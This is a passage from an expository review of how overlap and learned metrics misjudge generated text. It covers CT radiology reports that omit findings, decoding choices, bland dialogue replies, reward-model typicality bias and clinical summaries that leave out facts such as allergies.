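SAMF has the highest ROUGE-L in the table but reported none of the rarest findings. Even the rarest, pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart), occurs in 112 of the 1,564 scans, or about 7%. SAMF and Reg2Rg never mentioned it, while CT-CHAT mentioned it in one of the 112 scans and CLarGen in 80.

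Maye-Lasserre and colleagues treat a large gap between the two recalls as the hallmark of template collapse. The gap is informative only alongside the recalls. Reg2Rg has the smallest gap of the four older systems partly because it also misses four out of five common findings, and a system that always produced the same normal report would have no gap because both recalls would be zero.

The low recall is unlikely to come from the label extractor. When three general-purpose language models extracted the labels instead of the usual program, CLarGen's F1 stayed at about 0.50 and CT-CHAT's between 0.17 and 0.22. *RadSight* (2026) reports similar results on CT-RATE, where CT-CHAT and an older generator, CT2Rep, had competitive precision but recall below 16%.

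Maye-Lasserre and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.78 between BLEU-4 and F1 across systems. This adds little to the results in the table, because it is based on only five systems, one of which is CLarGen.

### Does the encoder or the language model lose the finding?

A report can omit an abnormality because the encoder did not capture it, or because the language model did not use what the encoder captured. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tested this with three encoders of increasing quality. For each encoder, they trained a linear classifier to detect the 18 abnormalities and an end-to-end generator, modeled on CT-CHAT, to write reports by predicting the next word.

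| System | F1 with CT-CLIP (weakest encoder) | F1 with Curia | F1 with HLIP (best encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.385 | 0.464 | 0.512 |
| End-to-end generator | 0.189 | 0.184 | 0.193 |
| CLarGen | 0.342 | 0.431 | 0.486 |

The best encoder raised the classifier's F1 by a third but did not change the generator's. The encoder's output contained information that a simple classifier could extract, but the generator did not include it in the report.

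How much information reaches the report depends on the generator. When Maye-Lasserre and colleagues connected HLIP to two other language models, F1 was 0.240 and 0.316, still far below the classifier's 0.512. A better encoding can also help an end-to-end system. *Better Tokens for Better 3D* (2025) changed how the program divides a scan into units for the language model, and its generator had a higher F1 than CT-CHAT.

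Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck*, blame the encoder. CT-CLIP describes each scan with 512 numbers, but two directions in that space account for 90% of the variation between scans. Replacing a language model of 8 billion parameters with one of 70 billion didn't help either: F1 went from 0.455 to 0.405. (These are averages weighted by prevalence, so they are not comparable with the macro F1 scores above.)

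Neither result rules out a fault in the generator. A classifier that used only those two directions was barely better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.552, while one that used the half of the directions with the least variation reached 0.746. So the encoding contains diagnostic information in directions that vary little. A larger language model trained on the same reports to predict the next word can develop the same tendency.

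In *Closing the Perception–Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions*, Lee, Janizek and Hong (2026) compared each generator's reports with a *readout*, a classifier that uses the same encoded scan as the generator. For a generator with ordinary training, macro F1 was 0.393 for the reports and 0.603 for the readout. In one patient, the readout detected medical material, calcified arteries (including the coronary arteries) and lung nodules, while the report described a normal examination.

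Lee and colleagues then restricted the readout to reporting each abnormality in exactly as many scans as the generator did, and the readout's F1 fell to 0.476. About 0.08 of the total gap of 0.21 remains when both report equally often, because the generator reports findings in the wrong patients. The other 0.13 or so arises because the generator reports too few findings, as expected if it mentions only abnormalities with a probability above one half, as in the arithmetic of the first section.

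### Detecting abnormalities before writing

CLarGen splits the work into detection, retrieval and writing. The detector is a small network on top of HLIP, with one learned query for each of the 18 abnormalities. Each query picks out the parts of the scan relevant to its abnormality, so that a small nodule doesn't vanish in an average over the whole chest. The loss for each label during training is

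$$-\alpha_c\,(1-p_t)^2\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the detector gives to the correct answer and $\alpha_c$ is larger for rarer abnormalities. When the detector already gives the correct answer 90%, the squared factor is 0.01, and at 50% it is 0.25. The many easy "absent" answers therefore have little influence, whereas in next-word training the many normal sentences have most of it.

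In the retrieval step, the program looks up five reports from the training set to serve as examples. It ranks them partly by how well their text matches the scan and partly by how well their labels agree with the detector. If **p** holds the detector's probabilities and **y** the labels of a stored report (1 for present, 0 for absent), the agreement is essentially

$$\frac{\mathbf p\cdot \mathbf y}{\sum_c p_c}-\frac{(\mathbf 1-\mathbf p)\cdot\mathbf y}{\sum_c (1-p_c)}.$$

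In an example with only three abnormalities, whose probabilities are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, a stored report that contains only the first scores 0.69, a normal report scores 0, and one that contains only the second scores −0.28. A report gets a bonus if it covers a probable finding that is missing from the examples chosen so far.

Finally, MedGemma-27B writes the report from the detector's list of findings, the five examples and data such as the patient's age and sex, with an instruction not to contradict the list. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues did not train this language model further, so that it would not learn the stock phrases of CT-RATE.

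They also varied what the language model receives. The version that gets only the image does need further training.

| Input to the language model | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.385 | 0.329 | 0.294 |
| Detector's labels only | 0.120 | 0.002 | 0.408 |
| Example reports only | 0.324 | 0.190 | 0.417 |
| Labels and example reports | 0.310 | 0.210 | 0.497 |

A developer who used BLEU or ROUGE-L to choose a version would pick the image-only one, which has the lowest F1. Reports generated from labels alone share almost no phrasing with the radiologists' reports (BLEU is 0.002), but they get more findings right than the image-only reports.

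The choice of retrieved examples can also raise text-overlap scores while lowering F1. Retrieving reports from similar-looking scans gives a higher ROUGE-L than CLarGen's method (0.330 against 0.298) but a lower F1 (0.393 against 0.486). Liang and colleagues also add retrieved sentences to a generator. When they replaced these with random sentences, F1 dropped from 0.480 to 0.462, while BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L rose very slightly.

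CLarGen's weakness is false alarms. A scan has 3.43 of the 18 abnormalities on average, but CLarGen reports 5.25. It omits 34% of the real ones, so it makes about 1.2 misses and 3.0 false alarms per scan. A constant normal report would have 3.4 misses and no false alarms, which is fewer total errors than CLarGen's 4.2. CLarGen does better if a miss is at least 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. That is easy to accept for fluid around the heart but less obvious for mild calcification of an artery. Most of the false alarms start in the detector, and the written reports repeat 84% of the detector's false alarms.

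The evidence for CLarGen comes from its developers and from a single dataset. The comparison also favors CLarGen, because its detector trains directly on the 18 labels that determine the F1 score, while the end-to-end generator learns from report text. None of these scores measures whether a report is right about anything outside the 18 labels, or whether it gives the correct size and location of a nodule.

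### Lowering the threshold for reporting

Lee and colleagues, a separate group, used one model for both detection and writing. It first marks each of the 18 abnormalities "yes" or "no", then writes a structured summary and the report. These answers strongly influence the text. When the researchers changed a single "no" to "yes" and let the model continue, the report included that finding 92% of the time.

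The yes-or-no answers alone made the reports worse. Lee and colleagues started with a version that writes the summary without yes-or-no questions, which had an F1 of 0.542 after some further training. Adding the questions reduced F1 to 0.505 and recall from 0.594 to 0.435. The model became less likely to report a finding because it answers "yes" only when "yes" is more probable than "no".

They corrected this by giving positive answers a weight *c* in training. If the true probability of an abnormality is η and the model gives "yes" a probability *q*, the expected loss is

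$$-c\,\eta\log q-(1-\eta)\log(1-q).$$

The value of *q* that minimizes it is

$$q^*=\frac{c\,\eta}{c\,\eta+1-\eta}, \qquad\text{and}\quad q^*>\tfrac12 \quad\text{when}\quad \eta>\frac{1}{1+c}.$$

With *c* = 10, the model outputs "yes" at any probability above 1/11. This is the same threshold as in the first section's pneumothorax example, where a miss was ten times as harmful as a false alarm. Lee and colleagues chose the threshold for each abnormality that gave the highest F1 on training patients, rather than setting the weights by harm.

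Questions and weights together raised F1 to 0.592. Weighting the names of findings in the summary, without the questions, had no clear effect (0.539). The unweighted model had still retained the information, since the F1 of its answers rose from 0.508 with the usual cutoff of one half to 0.610 with a separate cutoff for each abnormality.

F1 rose from 0.39 with ordinary training to 0.63 in the full-scale version, while ROUGE-L fell from 0.412 to 0.364. To find out why the scores moved in opposite directions, Lee and colleagues told a version of the model which template the radiologist had used (the report's opening and its pattern of normal statements). All the text-similarity scores rose substantially, but F1 barely changed, from 0.6239 to 0.6241. In a separate test, they supplied the correct findings instead, and F1 rose from 0.540 to 0.959 while the text scores changed only modestly. So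 on CT-RATE, the text scores depend much more on the template than on the findings.

GREEN, the newer metric based on a language model, also rose by 0.047 when Lee and colleagues supplied only the usual opening sentence of the right template. Of the findings GREEN counted as matching, 88% stated that something was normal.

### Changing only the decoding method

A developer can also cause or prevent template collapse by changing the decoding method, without retraining the model. In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) trained one vision-language model on 60,000 chest X-ray examinations and generated reports for 2,000 test images with six decoding methods.

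*Greedy* decoding always takes the most probable next word. *Beam search* extends several partial texts at once and looks for the most probable text overall. *Top-k* and *nucleus* sampling both draw the next word at random according to its probability. Top-*k* draws from the *k* most probable words, and nucleus from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to a set total, here 90%.

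A setting called the *temperature*, *T*, controls how strongly sampling favors likely words. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 30% to a word that reports a pneumothorax and 70% to the alternative. The program writes the pneumothorax word 30% of the time at *T* = 1, about 23% at *T* = 0.7, about 6% at *T* = 0.3, and never with greedy decoding.

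| Decoding method | Share of reports that differ | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Erased words | New associations with sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.3% | 0.78 | 0.29 | 32 | 0 |
| Beam search | 0.5% | 0.78 | 0.30 | 35 | 3 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 36% | 0.76 | 0.26 | 17 | 41 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 97% | 0.73 | 0.19 | 4 | 45 |
| Top-k | 100% | 0.71 | 0.14 | 5 | 25 |
| Nucleus | 100% | 0.69 | 0.15 | 3 | 65 |

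For 2,000 patients, greedy decoding produced about six different reports in total and beam search produced about ten, while 82% of the radiologists' reports differ from one another. Greedy decoding and beam search had the highest BERTScores.

A developer who tunes decoding on these scores would probably pick one of the methods that collapse. In *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation*, Presacan, Nik and colleagues (2025) ran 11 methods on five other medical tasks, and beam search had the best average rank on ROUGE. But the differences were small, and the median advantage of non-random methods was only 0.003.

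The last two columns of the table come from a comparison of the words in women's and men's reports. For each word, Parikh and colleagues computed

$$s(w)=\log\frac{\text{share of the words in women's reports that are } w}{\text{share of the words in men's reports that are } w}$$

and divided it by its standard error to get a score *z*. They did this once for the radiologists' reports and once for the generated ones. A word counts as *erased* if it is clearly associated with one sex in the radiologists' reports (*z* beyond ±2), has almost no association in the generated reports (*z* within ±1), and the change is statistically significant. "Mastectomy", which radiologists write mainly about women, and "AICD", an implanted defibrillator more common in men's reports, both lost their association under greedy or beam decoding.

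The measure captures only some of what template collapse removes. Radiologists mention "pneumothorax" about equally often for women and men (*z* = 0.15), so the measure would not count the word as erased even if a generator stopped using it altogether.

Sampling brought back most of the lost words but also created associations that the radiologists' reports don't have. At low temperature, the generated reports linked "pneumothorax" strongly with men (*z* = −5.69). The lack of new associations for greedy decoding in the table is weak evidence that it is fair, because greedy and beam decoding used only 22 to 38 different terms, so few words could show a new association.

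Parikh and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model, LLaVA-Rad. Greedy decoding again produced fewer distinct reports than sampling (46% against 91%) and erased more words (19 against 11). But the similarity scores differed by no more than 2%, and sampling introduced no more new associations than greedy decoding (five against six). Greedy decoding thus reduced variety in both models, but the size of the reduction and the side effects of sampling depended on the model.

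Sampling is also a poor way to recover missed findings. In the first section's example of 100 patients with a 30% chance of a pneumothorax, never reporting it does as much harm as 300 false alarms, and always reporting it does as much harm as 70. A program that samples at *T* = 1 reports a pneumothorax in about 30 of these patients, chosen at random. About nine of those reports are right and 21 are false alarms. The program also misses a pneumothorax in about 21 other patients, so the total harm equals that of about 231 false alarms. Lowering the threshold, as Lee and colleagues do, reduces the harm far more than sampling does.

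### Varied reports can still be wrong

Parikh and colleagues recommend reporting measures of diversity alongside the usual scores. These measures can reveal a failure without labels and, in the simplest case, without reference reports. A system that writes only six different reports for 2,000 patients must be wrong about many of them, because six reports can describe at most six combinations of findings.

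Varied reports can still be wrong. Shuffling a set of reports among the patients, as in the permutation test of Babar and colleagues, leaves every diversity measure in this section unchanged but gives most patients with an abnormality the wrong report. The model HULU-Med also produces varied reports, 99% of which differ, but its recall on the rarest findings is 0.058.

A generator can also add variety by inventing findings. In the comparison by Corbière and colleagues, most CT models did worse than a fixed normal report, largely because they added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported important findings per report. One model, Merlin, mentioned a hysterectomy in its reports for 84% of the scans in one collection, including 86% of those in which the radiologist had described a prostate.

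CT-CHAT behaved differently in that study than in the one by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues. It reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 57% of the CT-RATE scans whose reference mentions it and in 49% of those whose reference does not. A system that mostly writes normal reports would be unlikely to do this. The studies may have used different versions or settings, which can affect results. When Liang and colleagues tested two sizes of CT-CHAT, the smaller had a recall of 0.366 and the larger 0.131. Whether CT-CHAT reports atelectasis too often or keeps calling patients normal, its reports depend only weakly on the scan, but counting repeated reports would detect only the second problem.

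More variety is not always better, because radiologists use the same words for many healthy patients. In the X-ray test set, 18% of the reports repeat another one. Top-k and nucleus sampling never produced the same report twice, so they varied the text even where radiologists would have had no reason to.

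## Dialogue systems that answer "I don't know"

Dialogue researchers encountered a problem similar to template collapse a decade before the CT studies. Around 2015, several groups trained encoder-decoder networks to reply to messages, using millions of exchanges from Twitter or film subtitles. The replies were fluent, but many were much the same regardless of the message.

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) found that 0.45% of the sentences in their subtitle data contain "I don't know". After training on that data, the system gave one of four stock replies 32% of the time. Two of the four began with "I don't know", and another was "Oh my god".

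Dialogue systems answer "I don't know" partly because decoding favours stock wordings, as it does in chest reports. A model splits the probability of a sensible answer to "How old are you?" among dozens of ages. "I don't know" fits almost any question, so it can be more probable than any single age.

### Choosing a reply by mutual information

Li and colleagues changed the rule for choosing a reply. If *S* is the message and *T* a possible reply, the usual rule picks the *T* with the highest log *p(T | S)*. The new rule subtracts a penalty for replies that are common whatever the message:

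$$\hat T=\arg\max_T\;\{\log p(T\mid S)-\lambda\log p(T)\}.$$

Setting λ = 0 gives the usual rule, while λ = 1 selects the reply whose probability the message raises by the largest factor. The logarithm of that factor is the *mutual information* between this message and this reply.

The table gives a small example of the ranking flip. The log *p(T | S)* figures are per-word averages that Li and colleagues published for the message "How old are you?", and the log *p(T)* figures are invented.

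| Reply | log p(T \| S) | log p(T) | Score with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | −0.79 | −0.90 | −0.34 |
| I'm fine. | −1.06 | −1.20 | −0.46 |
| Twenty-five. | −1.64 | −3.50 | 0.11 |

The usual rule ranks "Twenty-five" last. That answer moves to first place once λ exceeds 0.33, because the question greatly raises its probability and barely changes that of "I don't know".

By Bayes' theorem, the same rule can be written as

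$$\hat T=\arg\max_T\;\{(1-\lambda)\log p(T\mid S)+\lambda\log p(S\mid T)\}.$$

The second term measures how well one could guess the message from the reply. The message is much easier to guess from "Twenty-five" than from "I don't know", which could follow almost anything.

In the first form, the penalty on log *p(T)* also penalizes fluent grammar, and the system began to choose ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied it only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence. In the second form, *p(S | T)* can be computed only once the reply is finished, so they used beam search to list a few hundred candidates and re-ranked them with a second network trained to predict messages from replies. Neither form changes how the main network learns.

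### Measuring variety with distinct-n

To measure the improvement, Li and colleagues introduced *distinct-n*, the number of different n-word sequences in the output divided by the total number of words. Ten replies of "I don't know" contain 30 words, three of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.1. The value falls as the output grows because new text mostly reuses earlier words. Only outputs of similar length are therefore comparable.

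The results below are for Twitter, with BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100. The last system is older and treats replying as a kind of translation.

| System | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Usual rule, greedy decoding | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Penalty on the first words | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Re-ranking by *p(S \| T)* | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
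| Phrase-based translation | 3.60 | 0.098 | 0.351 |

Judges who compared 1,000 pairs of replies preferred the re-ranked replies to those of every other system they saw. They had been told to favour specific replies over generic ones, so their preference confirms that the re-ranked replies were more specific, but it is weaker evidence of what people would like without that instruction. The judges preferred them even to the translation system's replies, which are the most varied in the table, so variety alone is a poor guide to quality here, as it is with CT reports.

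BLEU rose together with variety here, whereas for the CT generators it was highest for the versions that found the least disease. The test favoured this outcome, because Li and colleagues tuned λ to maximize BLEU and the selection of test conversations favoured interesting replies. But the tasks also differ. A normal chest report matches most other chest reports, while replies to different messages have so little in common that no stock sentence matches many of them. These systems gave dull replies more because of training and decoding than because of BLEU.

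A cruder overlap metric did favour a constant reply. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest that scored chatbots partly on F1, computed from the words a reply shares with the reference. The organizers found that answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" scored 19.6, above the best entry's 19.5. The chatbot that won the human evaluation had scored 17.8. Word order does not affect this F1, so a reply made of nine frequent words could score well. Babar and colleagues built a similar string of frequent words for X-ray reports.

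### Good replies that share no words with the reference

Overlap metrics have a more basic difficulty with conversation, which researchers call the *one-to-many problem*. A message has many good replies, and the reference is only one of them. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a friend who suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active," but "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" would also be fine. The two replies share no words and have opposite meanings, so even a perfect paraphrase detector would reject the second.

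Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters using 20 conversations from Twitter, which is casual chat, and 20 from a technical support forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five replies: one drawn at random, one written by a person, two picked from existing text by retrieval systems, and one produced by a neural generator. Twenty-five volunteers rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the ratings of the 23 who agreed reasonably well with the others. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the same replies.

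| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Greedy matching of word vectors | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 100 replies per collection, a correlation below about 0.2 could easily be due to chance, so no metric shows reliable agreement with people on Ubuntu. BLEU-2 does best on Twitter, but its correlation dropped to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words, so some of its agreement with the raters came from tokens that carry little meaning.

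The correlation for BLEU-2 also shrank in a larger sample. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), some of whom also worked on the earlier study, collected ratings for 4,104 Twitter replies and found a Spearman correlation of 0.04 for BLEU-2 and 0.05 for BLEU-4. Each reply had only one rating, and noise in single ratings lowers every correlation, but a learned metric still reached 0.43 on a held-out part of the same data.

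### Do embedding metrics reward bland replies?

A metric can score good specific replies too low or bland ones too high. It is natural to suspect the second fault in metrics like the embedding average, which gives each word a vector, averages the vectors over each sentence and takes the cosine similarity between the averages for the reply and the reference.

Geometry gives a reason for it. Scale the reference vectors $r_1,\dots,r_N$ to length one, and suppose a system gives the same reply, with vector *v* of length one, to every message. Its average score is

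$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N v\cdot r_i = v\cdot\bar r,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the references. The score is highest when *v* points in the direction of the mean, and there it equals $\|\bar r\|$. The square of that length is the average cosine between two references. If that average is 0.36, a system that answers each message with a real reply to some other message scores 0.36, and a fixed reply in the middle of the cloud scores 0.60.

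Whether "I don't know" lies near the middle is an empirical question, and there is little direct evidence. Liu and colleagues show one poor reply that the embedding metrics scored highly, in which a speaker tells someone who is very sad that they are "so happy for you". They attribute the score to the frequent word "i" and to the closeness of "happy" to "welcome", a word in the reference. That reply is more wrong than bland, and one example cannot establish that the metrics generally score bland replies higher.

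### More references and larger averages

Part of the problem comes from scoring answers against a single reference reply. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) tested metrics with one and with several human replies per message, and every metric agreed better with human raters when it had several. For whole systems, average scores over 100 conversations had almost no correlation with average human ratings when the metrics used single references, but the correlation was significant when they used several.

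Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) had people grade every reference from −1 to +1 for *deltaBLEU*. A reply earns more credit for matching a good reference and can lose credit for matching a bad one. This weighted BLEU agreed with human judgments better than ordinary BLEU did.

Metrics also correlate better with human judgments when scores are averaged over many replies, as Papineni and colleagues had expected for translation. Galley's group computed correlations over blocks of 100 replies and screened the references for quality, which Lowe and colleagues say is why their own correlations for single replies are lower. Averaging reduces random error but not a systematic preference for some kind of reply. When Lowe and colleagues averaged scores for each of four sources of replies, the correlation with people's ranking was 0.31 for BLEU-2 and −0.54 for BLEU-4. With only four sources, neither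 correlation can be distinguished from zero.

### Scores learned from human ratings

The learned metric of Lowe and colleagues, ADEM, predicts the rating a person would give. It turns the message, the reference and the reply into vectors *c*, *r* and *t* and computes

$$\text{score}=\frac{c^{\top}Mt+r^{\top}Nt-a}{b},$$

where training on the human ratings sets the matrices *M* and *N*. A reply can score well by fitting the message even if it shares no words with the reference, which addresses the one-to-many problem.

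Lowe and colleagues warned that ADEM would inherit a bias from its human raters. The raters scored how appropriate each reply was, and people often rate generic replies as highly appropriate because such replies suit so many situations.

*Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested this on Twitter conversations whose real replies people had rated 4 or higher out of 5. ADEM gave those replies an average score of 2.75, but gave "fantastic! how are you?" an average of 3.18 when it was the answer to every message. This is direct evidence that ADEM can reward a bland reply, and such evidence is missing for the embedding average. ADEM did not consistently favor bland replies, though, since "I will do" averaged 2.69 and "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" averaged 2.65. Its larger failing was that it barely separated good text from bad. The real replies still averaged 2.75 when they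 were written backwards.

Asking raters a different question can produce a different score. Sakaeda and Kawahara (2022), in *Generate, Evaluate, and Select*, trained an evaluator on ratings of how engaging Japanese replies were, then used it to choose among seven candidates. Compared with the greedy reply, people preferred the evaluator's choice in 44% of cases and the greedy reply in 21%. They also preferred the evaluator's choice to a random pick from the same seven, by 50% to 24%, so the gain came from the evaluator as well as from having varied candidates.

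### Raters who prefer familiar text

Current chatbots depend much more on learned scores. Developers collect human judgments of answers, train a *reward model* to predict them, and adjust the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. If raters favour the usual answer, that preference becomes part of the training objective.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference *typicality bias*. They model the reward for an answer *y* to a given prompt, apart from noise, as

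$$R(y)=U(y)+\alpha\log p_0(y),$$

where $U(y)$ is how good the answer really is and $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the language model gave it before this training. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings. Both answers in a pair had the same rating for correctness, so any difference in rated helpfulness had to come from something else. The estimate was 0.57 with one language model as the yardstick and 0.65 with another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. Some of this may be legitimate, since a more predictable answer can also be clearer, and equal correctness does not make two answers equally good.

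Training of this kind usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The best solution is then

$$p^*(y)\propto p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{U(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If three equally good answers have original probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and α is twice β, the exponent is 3 and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. Among equally good answers, this is the same as sampling at a temperature of one third. As the exponent grows, the model gets closer to always giving the most probable answer, which is the rule that made the early systems say "I don't know".

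Learned preference scores therefore repeat the fault of word overlap in part. They do not require shared words, and they can give a correct unusual answer more than a wrong usual one. But the unusual answer $y_2$ gets the higher reward over a usual answer $y_1$ only if

$$U(y_2)-U(y_1)>\alpha\log\frac{p_0(y_1)}{p_0(y_2)}.$$

A rarer answer has to be better than a common one to get the same score. If the ratings contain this disadvantage, a more accurate reward model does not remove it.

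Raters are probably not the only cause of sameness. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the fixed markers chat systems put around each turn also make answers more alike, even at high temperature. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models instead give more varied answers than the people they imitate, depending on the model and the data.

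### How similar chatbots' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on 100 open-ended requests, sampling 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

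Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers. Scores from reward models and language-model judges correlated less with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality. Some of that drop is inevitable, because correlations shrink when the ratings differ little. But they warn that if a reward model gives different scores to answers people like equally, a chatbot trained with it will overuse one of them.

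*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the size of the effect. It objects that the original study judged similarity only against pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have a cosine similarity of about 0.11. It instead uses pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the new baseline, so the excess is real but much smaller than it first appeared. The high baseline also shows that a similarity of 0.7 may only mean that two texts answer the same question.

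Schaeffer and colleagues also did not find two clusters. Of the metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 81% mention a river. A sculptor (18%), a pickpocket (16%) and a weaver (14%) come next, then a long tail of rarer images. Neither study has a human baseline, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of the paid participants had used a chatbot.

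The models still contain the rarer answers, much as the CT generators retained findings that their reports left out. Zhang and colleagues draw them out by asking for five answers with a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by their measure. Most of the benefit may come from asking for several answers at once, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found this method no better overall than a plain request for all the answers. Developers can also change how models are trained. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training methods that preserve rare, high-quality answers or reward novelty.

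Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

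## Clinical summaries that read well but omit or invent a critical fact

Language models also condense text for doctors, turning a radiologist's findings into an impression, the records of a hospital stay into a discharge summary, or a conversation with a patient into a note for the medical record. Products that draft such notes from a recording of the visit are called *AI scribes*. According to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), the NHS uses 27 of them, and regulators treat none as a medical device.

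An evaluator can check a clinical summary against its source text as well as against a reference summary. Most metrics for chest X-ray reports rely on a reference report because a program can't directly compare sentences with an image.

An *omission* is a fact in the source that the summary needs but lacks. An *unsupported statement*, which many papers call a hallucination, is one that the source does not back up. *Faithful AI in Medicine* (Xie, Schenck and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of unsupported statement. If a radiologist reported no fluid around the left lung, a summary that describes growing fluid there contradicts the source. If the radiologist wrote nothing about fluid on the right, a claim in the summary that there is some is unverifiable.

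Omissions are harder to define, because a summary has to leave out most of its source. Someone must first decide which facts it needs.

### A discharge summary without the allergy

Suppose a doctor writes this discharge summary, which serves as the reference: "The patient was admitted with pneumonia and treated with intravenous antibiotics. She improved and was discharged home in stable condition. She is allergic to penicillin. She should follow up with her primary care doctor in two weeks." It has 41 tokens, counting full stops.

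A program copies everything except the allergy. Its 35 tokens all occur in the reference in the same order, so precision is 1 and recall is 35/41, or 0.854. With β = 1.2, as in the first section,

$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2.44\times 1\times 0.854}{0.854+1.44\times 1}=0.91.$$

The table compares this with other invented versions. The terse one reads: "Admitted with pneumonia and given intravenous antibiotics. Went home well. Penicillin allergy. Primary care review in two weeks."

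| Version | Tokens | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the allergy | 35 | 35 | 0.91 |
| Leaves out the sentence about going home | 31 | 31 | 0.84 |
| "She has no known drug allergies" | 42 | 37 | 0.89 |
| "She is not allergic to penicillin" | 42 | 41 | 0.99 |
| Terse version with the allergy | 22 | 17 | 0.51 |

ROUGE-L penalizes an omission by the number of words left out, so omitting the allergy lowers the score less than omitting the sentence about going home. Denying the allergy lowers it least. In a 300-token summary, omitting the same six tokens would still give a score of 0.99.

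The penalty is even smaller when the omitted fact is rare. If one patient in ten has a drug allergy, a program that omits every allergy but is otherwise perfect loses about 0.009 from its average score. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI scribe made a similar mistake when it recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known" in a simulated medication history. This was one of only 46 errors in 2,160 items.

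The reference can also be at fault. Xie and colleagues point out that expert-written summaries sometimes omit important parts of the source. If the doctor in the example had left out the allergy, the program's faulty summary would score 1.00 and a complete one 0.93. No comparison with that reference could reveal the error, though a comparison with the hospital record could.

### Radiology impressions before large language models

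*Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) shows that a radiology summary can closely match a radiologist's wording and still get a fact wrong. The programs it describes wrote the impression of a chest X-ray report from the findings section. In one example, the radiologist's impression reports a pneumothorax and fluid around both lungs. A summary that denies the pneumothorax scores 0.77 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, while a correct summary in slightly different words scores 0.44.

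They measured correctness by running a label extractor on each generated impression and on the radiologist's, then computing a macro F1. They trained one system to predict the next word, as usual, and gave others additional training that rewarded either ROUGE-L or agreement with the radiologist's labels. The Stanford hospital test set had 18,827 reports, and the Rhode Island hospital test set had 29,494. Scores range from 0 to 100.

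| Training | Stanford: ROUGE-L | Stanford: factual F1 | Rhode Island: ROUGE-L | Rhode Island: factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| Rewarded for ROUGE-L | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Rewarded for correct labels | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |

At both hospitals, a developer who chose by ROUGE-L would pick the second system, although the third gets more findings right. But rewarding high ROUGE-L scores also made the summaries considerably more accurate, which surprised Zhang and colleagues.

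This is probably because the original system's writing was even more generic than the radiologists'. It wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its impressions for Stanford's validation reports, compared with 17% for the radiologists, so matching the references more closely would mean using the phrase less.

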